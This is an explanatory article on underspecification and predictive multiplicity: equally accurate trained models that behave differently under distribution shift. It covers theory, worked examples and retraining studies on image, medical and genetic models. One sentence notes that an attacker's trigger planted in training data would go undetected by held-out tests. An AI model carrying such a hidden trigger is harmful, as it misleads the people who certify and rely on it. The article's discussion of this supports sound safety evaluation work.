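# Underspecification and predictive multiplicity in trained models

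## What underspecification and predictive multiplicity mean

A procedure for producing machine-learning models is underspecified when it could return many different models that score about equally well on the usual test but behave differently on other inputs. A prediction problem has a related property, predictive multiplicity, when several models solve it about equally well but give conflicting predictions for the same case, such as the same loan applicant. Both matter whenever someone has to decide from a test score whether to trust a particular model. Statisticians have known the underlying effect for decades, and machine-learning research on it has grown quickly since about 2019.

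### Training, seeds and the held-out test

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, and returns an output, such as "malignant" or "benign". To train a neural network, developers collect examples with known answers and give the weights random starting values. An optimiser then runs small batches of examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers (the loss), and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. After many such steps, the developers stop and keep the weights. Carrying out this process once is called a training run, and it produces one model.

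The training pipeline is everything that turns data into a released model: the data, the architecture (the form of the function), the optimiser, its settings, and the rule developers use to choose which model to keep. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines the pipeline to include validation as well as training.

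Computers generate "random" numbers from a formula that starts at a single number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. In a training run the seed usually fixes the starting weights and the order in which the examples arrive, but this varies between pipelines. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed determined both in one set of image experiments, but only the starting weights for a model trained on chess, where the data order stayed fixed. Results reported "over five seeds" therefore need a note on what the seeds changed.

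Either source of randomness seems to be enough by itself. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for small language models trained under three conditions, with five runs each: varying both the starting weights and the data order, varying only the starting weights, and varying only the data order. The standard deviations of the final loss were 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072 respectively. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the differences among these figures mean little, but their closeness suggests that the effects of the two sources do not simply add up.

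The seed carries no information about the task. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. Its standard example of an arbitrary choice is the seed, whose effect a developer learns only by training the model and examining the result. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) adds that hardware can also influence the result in this way.

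Developers set aside part of the data before training and test the finished model on it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Let P be the distribution that the training data came from, meaning all possible inputs and answers with their frequencies. For a model f, let R_P(f) be the probability that f gives a wrong output on a new example from P. The fraction of errors on n held-out examples from P estimates R_P(f), with a standard error of √(R_P(f) × (1 − R_P(f)) / n). With a true error of 4% and 10,000 test examples, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points.

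Some of the spread in test scores between runs is therefore sampling noise from the finite test set. Distribution-wise variance is the variation between runs in R_P(f), which excludes that noise.

R_P(f) is an average over P, so even a perfect estimate of it does not show which input features the model relies on. It also gives almost no information about how the model behaves on inputs that are rare or absent under P.

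### Near-optimal sets and conflicting predictions

Take a class of models F, for instance all the functions that one architecture can express, and a reference model f₀ with acceptable error. Choose a tolerance ε, such as half a percentage point. The near-optimal set is then

N(ε) = { f in F : R_P(f) ≤ R_P(f₀) + ε },

that is, every model in the class whose error exceeds the reference model's by no more than the tolerance. The reference is often the best model that the developers could find. Many authors call this the Rashomon set, and "ε-level set" and "set of good models" also occur.

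Nobody can observe R_P directly, so working definitions use an error rate on actual data instead. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use error on the training data, which they consider reasonable for the simple models they study. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses error on a test set. Test error is safer for flexible neural networks, because they can fit their training data almost perfectly and still do badly on new examples.

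The tolerance is also a judgement. Marx and colleagues argue for a value above zero because a model that is slightly worse on the available data may turn out better in deployment. They recommend setting ε from confidence intervals, so that the set probably contains the model that would perform best in deployment. Ganesh and colleagues object that most definitions compare models on loss alone. They count two models as equivalent only if the models are within a threshold of each other on every measure the developer cares about. For the lesion classifier, that could mean both overall accuracy and the share of cancers missed. Whichever definition is used, researchers usually cannot list the whole set, a task that *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes as generally intractable. They instead sample the set by retraining, or search it for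 members with a particular property.

Predictive multiplicity exists when models in the near-optimal set give conflicting predictions for the same input. Marx and colleagues illustrate it with 100 data points and two yes-or-no features. There are 25 points for each combination of features, and the correct label is positive when exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier, which separates positives from negatives with a straight line, must misclassify at least one group of 25. Four classifiers reach that minimum, each misclassifying a different group. All four have an error rate of 25%, but any two conflict on 50 of the 100 points. Their disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models give different outputs, is therefore 50%. The tolerance in this example is zero, and a better tie-breaking rule would not help because the four models are equally accurate.

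Predictive multiplicity differs from variance in the textbook sense, which measures how much a fitted model's predictions would change with a different sample of training data. Ganesh and colleagues explain that multiplicity includes variation from any choice in the pipeline, but only among models good enough to pass selection.

Two models can also agree on an output while relying on different evidence. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity and looks for it by comparing which input features appear to drive each model's output. The paper cautions that such comparisons are not conclusive about a model's inner mechanism. This difference does no visible harm on familiar inputs, but it begins to matter once the inputs change.

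### Distribution shift and underspecification

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to train and test a model and the inputs it receives in use. The inputs in use might come from a new camera, another hospital or a different season. Q denotes their distribution, and R_Q(f) denotes the model's error on it. The held-out test estimates R_P(f), but the reasoning behind the test does not imply any relation between R_P(f) and R_Q(f).

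A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models with nearly equal R_P but different behaviour elsewhere. The models often differ in R_Q, but they can also differ in something that an average over P hides, such as accuracy for a small group of patients. D'Amour and Heller describe underspecification as the gap between what practitioners want from a model and what their pipeline enforces. For example, a developer may want a classifier that responds to the lesion itself, but the pipeline enforces only correct outputs on photographs like those in the data set.

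Predictive multiplicity and underspecification overlap but are not the same. Marx and colleagues define predictive multiplicity for a prediction problem (a data set, a model class and a tolerance), and the conflicting predictions occur on that data set. Underspecification is a property of a pipeline, and the models it could return may agree on every input from P and disagree only on inputs from Q. A pipeline may also reach only a small part of the near-optimal set. Even if ten runs behave alike, the set may still contain very different models that this optimiser seldom finds.

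### Structural and underspecified failures

A model can do well on P and badly on Q for at least two reasons, and a single failed model looks much the same in either case. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures caused by underspecification from those caused by a structural mismatch between the training and deployment domains. The lesion classifier, with invented numbers, shows the difference.

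Suppose doctors at the training clinic sometimes draw ink marks on the skin beside a lesion before photographing it. One lesion in five is malignant. Nobody draws marks at the clinics that will use the model.

In a structural failure, the ink carries information that the rest of the photograph lacks. Suppose the doctors know the patient's history when they mark the skin, so the ink matches the diagnosis in 99% of cases, while the best reading of the lesion alone is right in 96%. A model that uses only the ink has R_P = 1%, and a model that ignores it has an R_P of at least 4%. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, every model in the near-optimal set must use the ink, so every successful run will share the defect, whatever its seed. At the new clinics, a model that uses only the ink calls every lesion benign, so R_Q = 20% and every error is a missed cancer.

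In an underspecified failure, the ink adds no information beyond the lesion's appearance. Suppose the doctors mark exactly those lesions that look suspicious to a trained observer. A model that relies on the ink and a model that relies on the lesion's appearance then give identical outputs on every photograph from P, each with R_P = 4%. On Q, the first model's error is again 20%, while the second's stays at 4% if the lesions are similar. Both models are in the near-optimal set and the held-out test can't distinguish them, so the seed may determine which one the developers get.

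The two cases need different remedies. Retraining and picking the model with the best test score doesn't fix a structural failure, because models that rely on the ink score better. The developers have to change the data or the objective, for example by cropping the marks out, and accept a higher R_P. In the underspecified case, an acceptable model that is just as accurate on P already exists, and the developers need a further requirement to select it. They can impose one with a stress test, an evaluation designed to check a behaviour that the held-out test does not determine. Here, the stress test could simply be a set of photographs without ink.

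Running several seeds can show that a pipeline is underspecified, but can't rule it out. If runs with equal R_P differ on Q by more than test noise can explain, the pipeline is underspecified. If they all fail alike, the cause may be structural, or the optimiser may lead every run to rely on the ink because ink is easy to detect, even though equally accurate models that use the lesion exist. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that in an underspecified setting a high score can be an accident, so the next run may not repeat a good result on Q.

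Which of the two failures a pipeline has also depends on the tolerance ε. In the structural example, the lesion-reader is three points less accurate than the ink-follower. If a developer sets ε at three points, the lesion-reader enters the near-optimal set and the pipeline counts as underspecified. Test results cannot settle how much accuracy on P to give up for better behaviour on Q, because that is a decision about the application.

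Not every shift exposes large differences between runs. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced a collection of data sets with real-world shifts, reports an average standard deviation between runs of 2.6% on shifted data and 2.0% on unshifted data, after excluding two data sets with small evaluation groups. It suggests that the gap may be small because the training data came from several domains and the researchers used shifted data for model selection. Both provide information that a pipeline validated only on P would lack.

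### Origin of the terms

The idea entered the modern literature with the statistician Leo Breiman's essay on the two cultures of statistical modelling. Breiman (2001) named it the "Rashomon effect" after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same event. His simplest example is choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression. Of the roughly 140,000 possible choices, usually many come within 1% of the lowest error, yet they differ in which variables appear important. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Breiman argued that if equally good models give different explanations of nature, an analyst should not believe any one of those explanations. His partial remedy was to average over many models. This was an early case for ensembles, now standard,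 in which developers combine the outputs of several trained models into one.

The term "Rashomon set" comes from work by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, published in 2019. Marx and colleagues defined predictive multiplicity in a paper that circulated the same year and appeared at a conference in 2020. They shifted the focus from explanations to the people affected by predictions, such as defendants whose risk label depends on which of several equally accurate models a court happens to use.

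D'Amour and colleagues introduced "underspecification" in this sense in a 2020 preprint, published in a journal in 2022. They retrained production-scale systems with different seeds and found that performance varied much more on stress tests than on held-out tests. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, a commentary on Breiman's essay, D'Amour (2021) admits he noticed only afterwards that Breiman had already run a small version of the experiment. He also argues that the problem grew as models became more accurate, because the gains came from ever more flexible model classes, which contain many more ways to predict well. He contrasts this with the natural hope that accuracy would shrink the problem, since a model that imitates nature closely enough might have to copy its workings.

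### Why safety engineers care

An authority approves a certified model, the one fixed set of weights that a developer releases, but much of the supporting evidence concerns the procedure that produced it. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to show that their training process is reproducible and to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, which random initialisation can affect. Separate objectives cover the trained model's performance on the test data and its stability when inputs fluctuate, for instance through sensor noise. Developers then freeze the model and convert it for the aircraft's hardware. Underspecification makes it risky to substitute evidence about the procedure for evidence about the model, or the reverse. The released run may be a poor one even if the average over 20 runs is good.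 A good held-out score for the released model does not show how it will behave on Q, and more test data from P would not change that. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) adds that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. EASA's guidance is still provisional, and the agency put a proposed Issue 03 out for consultation until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

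## Theory of why equal test scores leave behaviour undetermined

The lesion classifier that relies on ink has a simple linear counterpart. If a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ = x₂ = y in every training example, its prediction on those examples is (w₁ + w₂)y. Every pair of weights that sums to 1 therefore fits perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (10, −9). All four have zero error on a held-out test set from the same distribution, however large the set is. But if x₁ rises by one unit in deployment while x₂ stays the same, their predictions rise by 1, 0, ½ and 10 respectively.

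The starting weights determine which of these fits a run returns. Because the two features are equal in every example, each step of gradient descent, the standard optimiser, changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ stays constant. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), while one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). Developers could make the result repeatable by starting every run at zero, which always leads to (½, ½), but that result may not be right. If only x₁ matters in deployment, the correct weights are (1, 0), which fit the training data no better than the other solutions do.

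*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves a more general version with an input v that is always zero under P. Two models are identical except that one ignores v and the other gives it a large weight. Their outputs on P are the same, so every score computed from those outputs is also the same, including accuracy and calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). If v becomes active in deployment, the second model's accuracy can fall below the first's by any chosen margin under 50 percentage points. A sensor channel that reads zero in normal conditions would behave like v, as would a trigger that an attacker planted in the training data.

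A second theorem covers inputs that are nearly always zero. If v has a variance of at most ε² under P, the gap between the two models' scores shrinks to zero as ε does. A numerical check compared the models' coverage, which is the share of cases in which a model's set of candidate answers contains the right one. The gap in coverage stayed below 0.005 up to ε = 0.1, while the measured difference in how the models used their inputs stayed near 0.4 throughout.

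Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that a certifier has to inspect the model's structure, and that black-box access alone is not enough to certify against this failure before deployment. This seems too strong as practical advice. The theorem restricts the certifier to inputs drawn from P, but anyone who suspects v can feed a black box an input with v = 1 and see whether the output changes. The difficulty is knowing to test v. Structural evidence can also be ambiguous. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with nearly identical output distributions but highly dissimilar internal representations, so an internal difference between two models does not by itself show that either is defective.

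### A bound on disagreement

Two accurate models cannot disagree on much of P. Let f₁ and f₂ be classifiers with two possible answers and with errors e₁ and e₂ on P, and let A be the set of cases on which they disagree. Exactly one of them is wrong on each case in A, so every such case counts towards either e₁ or e₂. Hence

P(A) = e₁ + e₂ − 2 × P(both wrong) ≤ e₁ + e₂.

The share of P on which two models disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. The four linear classifiers that Marx and colleagues constructed reach this limit. Two models with 1% error each, for example, disagree on at most 2% of P.

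That limit offers little protection if deployment concentrates on A. Suppose the models disagree on exactly 2% of P, and Q contains only those cases, in their original proportions. Each case is then 1/0.02 = 50 times as common as before. Exactly one model is wrong on each case, so R_Q(f₁) + R_Q(f₂) = 100%, and with e₁ = e₂ each model has an error of 50% on Q. If Q instead contained only the 1% of cases that f₁ gets wrong, they would be 100 times as common, and f₁ would always fail while f₂ always succeeded. If the models share some errors, A is smaller and the shift has to be more extreme. With disagreement on 0.5% of P, for example, the factor rises from 50 to 200.

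A limit on this density ratio would limit the damage. Suppose no case is more than M times as common under Q as under P. Then

R_Q(f) ≤ M × R_P(f),

and the disagreement rate on Q is at most M(e₁ + e₂). For two models with 1% error and M = 5, each model's error on Q is at most 5% and they disagree on at most 10% of cases. At M = 50 the limit on disagreement reaches 100% and is no longer informative. A "case" here includes the right answer as well as the input. If the right answers stay the same for each input, a limit on the inputs alone is enough.

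Developers can sometimes justify a value of M. If a hospital has twice as many elderly patients as the training hospital but its patients are otherwise similar, M is about 2. For inputs absent from P, however, the ratio's denominator is zero, so no finite M exists. The errors e₁ and e₂ then imply nothing about behaviour on those inputs. This can happen even when a shift looks trivial to a person. For example, photographs from a new camera may have a noise pattern that differs from that of every possible training photograph. The models may still do well on them, but the bound gives no reason to expect it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep-learning theory, therefore treats the purpose of theory in this area as making explicit the assumptions that link P to Q.

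Real models usually disagree much less than the worst case allows. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) compares near-optimal forecasting models with theoretical limits on how far their forecasts could diverge. These limits apply to whole forecast trajectories, unlike the classification bound above. The largest observed differences in the forecasts' size, step-to-step changes and volatility were at most 6.8% of the theoretical limits. But they were still large in absolute terms, averaging between 16.9 and 21.4 times the error scale of a naive forecast, so falling far below the limits is poor evidence that disagreement is harmless.

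### Rare and impossible prompts

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or part of a word, given the text so far. Its test loss is an average over text drawn from a distribution P. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that this loss doesn't depend on how the model continues a prompt that has zero probability under P. Their example is an artificial language in which every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so no string can begin with "abaa". Given this prompt, a model might or might not add enough b's to balance the letters, and its test loss is the same either way.

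Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on this language. Averaged over 20 seeds, the models balanced the letters on 43.7% of impossible prompts. The rate for an untrained model was zero, so ordinary training favours some continuations over others. They attribute this to inductive biases, the tendency of an architecture and optimiser to produce certain solutions when the data allow several. Two further models, trained with an extra loss term that used either helpful or misleading examples, reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates.

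Few real prompts have a probability of exactly zero, but average loss constrains behaviour on very rare prompts almost as little. Suppose that one prompt in a million belongs to some unusual class, and that two models' losses on the continuations differ by 10 for that class and are equal for all other prompts. Their average losses then differ by 0.00001. The small language models described earlier varied by about 0.008 between runs, so nobody would notice the gap. Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In an idealised setting, they take a distribution that supports this ability and construct another with arbitrarily similar loss that lacks the ability on sufficiently long prompts. The proof shows that such a model exists, but not how often training would find one.

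### Fitting an epidemic from early data

D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model to show the same problem with only two parameters. Let s be the share of the population still susceptible and i the share currently infected. The transmission rate is b, and people stay infectious for D days on average. Then

ds/dt = −b × s × i

di/dt = b × s × i − i/D.

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to di/dt ≈ (b − 1/D) × i. Infections grow exponentially at the rate b − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not b and D separately.

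The growth rate is 0.3 per day both when b = 0.5 and D = 5 (0.5 − 1/5) and when b = 0.4 and D = 10 (0.4 − 1/10). Infections double about every 2.3 days in both epidemics, so a modeller with only early data can't tell them apart.

The peaks are very different. Infections stop growing when b × s = 1/D, that is, when s has fallen to 1/R₀, where R₀ = bD is the number of people whom one case infects at the start. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share infected at that moment:

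peak = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀.

The first epidemic has R₀ = 2.5 and peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once. The second has R₀ = 4 and peaks at about 40%. A hospital planner would need to know which to expect, but a model can fit the early data perfectly and still predict either one. D'Amour and colleagues show that the trajectory a training run returns depends on where the optimiser started. A clinical study that measured the infectious period D directly would remove the ambiguity, whereas more case counts from the same early days would hardly help.

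Later case counts help distinguish the two epidemics, because the growth rate at any moment is b × s − 1/D. Once 5% of people have caught the disease, the two rates are 0.275 and 0.28 per day, which are hard to tell apart using noisy reports. At 30% they are 0.15 and 0.18, and at 60% the first epidemic has peaked while the second is still growing at 0.06 per day.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, work out how much data it takes to separate two such candidates. Suppose two functions differ by ε_W (root mean square) over the training range, and each of n observations has random noise of standard deviation σ. For any rule that tries to decide which function produced the data, there is at least one of the two that the rule identifies correctly with a probability of no more than

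Φ(√n × ε_W / (2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ε_W = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and n = 100, the limit is about 60%, only slightly better than guessing. With 10,000 observations it rises to over 99%. More data from P can therefore resolve the ambiguity if the candidates differ slightly on P, but not if they coincide there, since ε_W is then zero.

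Data from just outside the training range can be much more informative. If the candidates diverge by at least r per unit of distance beyond the edge, their average difference over a strip of width √3 × ε_W / r is at least ε_W. With ε_W = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the strip is only about 0.17 units wide. The developers still need enough observations there to overcome the noise, and they have to know in which direction deployment inputs will leave the range.

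Aguilar and colleagues compared the sine function with a polynomial that closely approximates it between −π and π. At 3π, the sine is 0 but the polynomial is about 796. They trained a neural network on noise-free values of the sine between −π and π. Its relative error was 0.3% in that range and 156% between π and 3π. When they gave the same architecture sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, its error was 0.3% in both ranges. The data were the same, so the choice of inputs made the difference. Networks trained on x from three different seeds had similar errors outside the training range, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem.

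### The random-feature theorem

In the examples so far, the models agree exactly or almost exactly on P. D'Amour and colleagues also prove a result about models that have equal error on P but make different predictions only because their seeds differ. The models are random-feature models, which are two-layer neural networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. The seed sets the first layer, so two runs on the same data use different features. The result assumes that the true answer is a linear function of the input, and that the number of training examples n, the number of input dimensions d and the number of random features k all grow towards infinity in fixed proportion.

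In this limit, the random differences between first layers average out. Two independently seeded models therefore have the same error on P, so no held-out test can rank them, even with unlimited data.

The models still make different mistakes. At this scale, a random-feature model behaves like a linear function plus a noise-like component. The difference between its effective linear coefficients and the true ones is the direction of its error. These directions are nearly orthogonal for independently seeded models, so an input change that one model handles badly has almost no effect on another model's error.

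D'Amour and colleagues then build a shift against one particular model by moving the average input a small distance along that model's u. A simplified calculation shows the effect. Ignore the noise-like component, and scale the inputs so that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. The model's mean squared error on P is then ‖u‖², the squared length of u. Moving every input a distance c along u raises it to

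(1 + c²) × ‖u‖².

With c = √2, the targeted model's error triples. A sibling's error grows by a factor of 1 + c² × cos²θ, where θ is the angle between its error vector u′ and u. If cos θ is 0.1, the sibling's error rises by only 2%. In 10,000 dimensions a typical input has a length of about 100, so the shift moves it by about 1.4% of its length. In the full analysis, the targeted model's error also roughly triples and its siblings' errors barely change. Every sibling has its own harmful shift, so developers cannot avoid the problem by finding a better seed.

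The most restrictive assumption is that someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the trained model, whereas a new clinic doesn't choose its camera to exploit a classifier's errors. In the simplified calculation, a shift of the same length in a random direction would raise the error by an average of c²/d, or 0.02% in 10,000 dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that equally accurate models can have different weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary deployment exposes them. The linear target and the infinite-size limit make the mathematics exact, but they are also far from practice. Most tasks that call for deep networks are not linear, and deep networks adjust all their layers during training.

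### Overparameterisation and deep networks

D'Amour and colleagues name overparameterisation, having more adjustable weights than the data can determine, as a cause of underspecification. In a linear model with n training examples and k > n weights, the weight settings that fit the examples perfectly, if any exist, form a space of at least k − n dimensions, and this minimum rises as weights are added. Underspecification can also occur without overparameterisation. The two-feature model and the epidemic model each have only two adjustable parameters, yet they remain ambiguous even with unlimited data of the same kind.

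Nor do extra parameters always make runs differ more. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, derive the exact disagreement between random-feature models that share training data but have different random weights. They measure it as the mean squared difference between the two outputs. When k exceeds n and training adds no penalty on large weights, their formula makes this disagreement proportional to

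n / (k − n).

The ratio is 1 with twice as many features as examples, and 0.1 with 11 times as many. As k grows without limit, the ratio falls to zero and the training data alone determine the model. The space of perfect fits keeps growing, but this pipeline returns increasingly similar models from it.

When models that differ only in their random seed give the same outputs, they also make the same errors. A distribution shift constructed to harm one then harms all of them, and comparing the models would not reveal the errors. Models trained on different samples of data still disagree in this case, so resampling the data can expose variation that changing the seed misses.

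The theoretical results are more favourable for shifts that are not designed against a particular model. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies random-feature models when the spread of the inputs and the correlations among them change but the correct answers do not. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that adding features beyond the number of examples never increases the average error under such a shift. They also find that, without a penalty on large weights, error on Q is an exact linear function of error on P as the number of features varies. These results are compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' theorem because that theorem concerns one model and a shift in the average input that is chosen to exploit it, whereas Tripuraneni and colleagues average over random weights and fix the shift in advance.

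Lee and colleagues prove a similar linear relation for disagreement and test it on real images, using 1,000 training examples and between 3,000 and 49,000 random features. Disagreement on shifted images was linearly related to disagreement on familiar ones in all three data sets, including tissue slides from different hospitals. Error showed no clear linear relation on the tissue slides or on one of the other two sets, which they attribute to a change in how images relate to labels. A developer who infers error on shifted data from disagreement alone could be misled.

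Some of this carries over to deep networks that learn their own features. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that wide networks of different sizes make closely matching predictions early in training, but their predictions diverge on harder tasks and later in training. In theory, the variance of predictions between random initializations is inversely proportional to width for sufficiently wide networks. Doubling the width therefore reduces the standard deviation by only about 29%, and further finite-width effects can build up late in training. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) finds that networks that learn features more strongly are closer to the infinite-width limit, although it solves the equations for feature learning only in two-layer networks and deep linear networks.

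The least certain step is that siblings' errors are nearly orthogonal, which none of these results establishes for deep networks. If deep networks trained on the same data share most of their errors, a shift that harms one will usually harm the others, and the failure will look structural. If they share few, the seed could matter a great deal under shift, even without an adversary. Only retraining experiments can show how much their errors overlap.

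## Retraining experiments on image, medical and genetic models

D'Amour and colleagues ran retraining experiments in 2020 with pipelines that recognise photographs, read medical images, predict kidney injury and score genetic risk, and with BERT-based language models. More recent studies in medicine, driving and robotics have repeated parts of these experiments, mostly with only two to five runs.

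### The protocol

The researchers train several models from nearly identical pipelines, changing only a detail that should not matter for the task, usually the random seed. They confirm that the held-out scores are almost equal, so a developer following standard practice would have no reason to prefer one. They then run the same stress tests on all the models.

D'Amour and colleagues examine the results in three ways. They compare the spread of stress-test scores with the spread of held-out scores. They check whether a model's held-out score predicts its stress-test score. If it does, a developer could avoid the worst models by releasing the one with the best held-out score. Finally, they look for systematic differences between individual models, since two models with the same average score can fail on different cases.

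Sampling noise often widens the spread in accuracy more on stress tests than on the held-out test, because stress tests tend to have fewer examples and accuracies closer to 50%, where the noise is greatest.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar photographs

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet with different seeds. The models' accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. For stress tests, the researchers used ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur and pixelation to the same test images. On strongly pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A model two standard deviations above the mean would therefore beat one two below it by almost 10 points on these images, compared with 0.4 points on clean ones.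 The test has 50,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of at most 0.22 points, which is too small to explain the spread on pixelated images.

D'Amour and Heller later wrote that performance on some corrupted sets varied by "orders of magnitude more" than on the standard test. The pixelation figures give a ratio of about 24, a little over one order of magnitude. Performance varied less under other corruptions, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points for altered contrast and 0.3 for brightness. A model that did well on one corruption could do poorly on another, so no single stress test identified the best run.

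More pretraining data did not remove the variation. D'Amour and colleagues took a larger network, pretrained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times with different seeds. Accuracy rose to 86.2%, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The spread fell to 0.8 points on pixelated images but rose to 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. All 30 models started from the same pretrained weights, so the differences arose only in fine-tuning. Repeating the pretraining might have added more variation.

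The researchers also tested the models on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The ResNet-50 models averaged about 26% accuracy there, and changing the seed had little effect on that score (the standard deviation was 0.2 points). But replacing one model with another changed the predicted category for 51% of the images on average, up from 16% on ImageNet. Part of this increase follows from the lower accuracy, because two models that are both wrong can choose different wrong categories.

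The 16% figure also sets a lower limit on how much the models' errors overlap. Two models disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so this can happen on at most 16% of ImageNet images. If the models are equally accurate, each is the only one that is right on at most 8%. Each model is wrong on about 24% of images, so at least two thirds of its errors fall on images that the other also gets wrong. If their errors were independent, that share would be 24%. The nearly orthogonal errors in the random-feature theorem therefore describe these networks poorly on P, although some of the shared errors may come from mislabelled or ambiguous photographs.

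### Retinal and skin images

D'Amour and Heller describe the two medical imaging pipelines as research precursors of medical applications, and the team validated these precursors only on randomly held-out data. The retinal models detect diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the back of the eye. The team scored them by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. The stress test used images from a camera type absent from the training data. On these images, the AUC varied more between seeds than a developer would have expected from the standard test.

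The retinal models also differed systematically. D'Amour and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed and found that their calibration was nearly identical for every familiar camera but clearly different for the new one. In a clinic with the new camera, the same predicted risk would therefore correspond to a different actual rate of disease depending on which model the developer had released. Clinicians using a fixed referral threshold would also send different numbers of patients to a specialist.

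The skin models recognise common skin conditions in photographs. Their overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but their accuracy for patients of a given estimated skin type varied more. The overall average hid these differences, which appeared even among familiar kinds of patients.

This result is harder to interpret than the one for cameras. The variation was most noticeable for skin types II and IV, which made up about 11% and 20% of the test cases. If the small spread in overall accuracy were sampling noise, random groups of these sizes would show about 3.1 and 2.3 times that spread. Sampling noise alone could therefore explain differences up to roughly those multiples. The skin types are also uncertain, because laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated them from photographs.

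### Kidney injury and genetic risk

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital records. They used five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent network, a design that processes a sequence of events in order. The records contain physiological information, such as blood creatinine levels, but also reflect hospital routines, such as the time of day when staff take samples. Both kinds of information can help prediction in the hospitals that supplied the data, but routines may differ elsewhere.

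The researchers changed the timing of laboratory tests in the records but left the measured values alone. If a model relied only on physiology, its predictions should hardly change. The predictions of the 15 models changed by different amounts, so the pipeline had not determined how much they relied on hospital routine. Because the models used three different architectures, the random seed doesn't explain all of the variation. The altered records are artificial, so they don't show how much accuracy a model would lose at a particular hospital.

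The genetic study used linear models rather than neural networks. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. People often inherit neighbouring variants together, so several variants can be almost interchangeable as markers of the same stretch of DNA. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using a randomly chosen marker from every group of such variants. They fitted the predictors to data from British participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, and also tested them on non-British participants.

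This is a real version of the earlier example in which two features are equal throughout the training data. Variants that usually occur together in one population may do so less often in another, where the choice of marker then affects how well a predictor performs. The rank correlation between the predictors' performance in the two groups was only 0.135. If the scores are roughly normal, the better of two predictors among British participants is also better in the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Held-out British data would therefore be of little help in choosing a predictor for the other group.

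### How far the design reaches

A clear difference between two runs shows that the pipeline does not fully determine a property, but retraining with new seeds cannot show the full range of near-optimal models. *Predicting is not Understanding* trained groups of models, forcing each to rely on different features, and standard training had missed most of the predictive features that this procedure found. The variation between seeds is therefore a lower bound on how far equally accurate models can differ.

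The experiments also do not show how often underspecification causes failures in deployed models. D'Amour and colleagues chose their stress tests because they had reason to suspect problems, and they did not follow a released product. To attribute a model's failure at a hospital to underspecification, investigators would have to retrain the same pipeline and find an equally accurate model that succeeds where the released one failed.

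### Later studies in medical imaging

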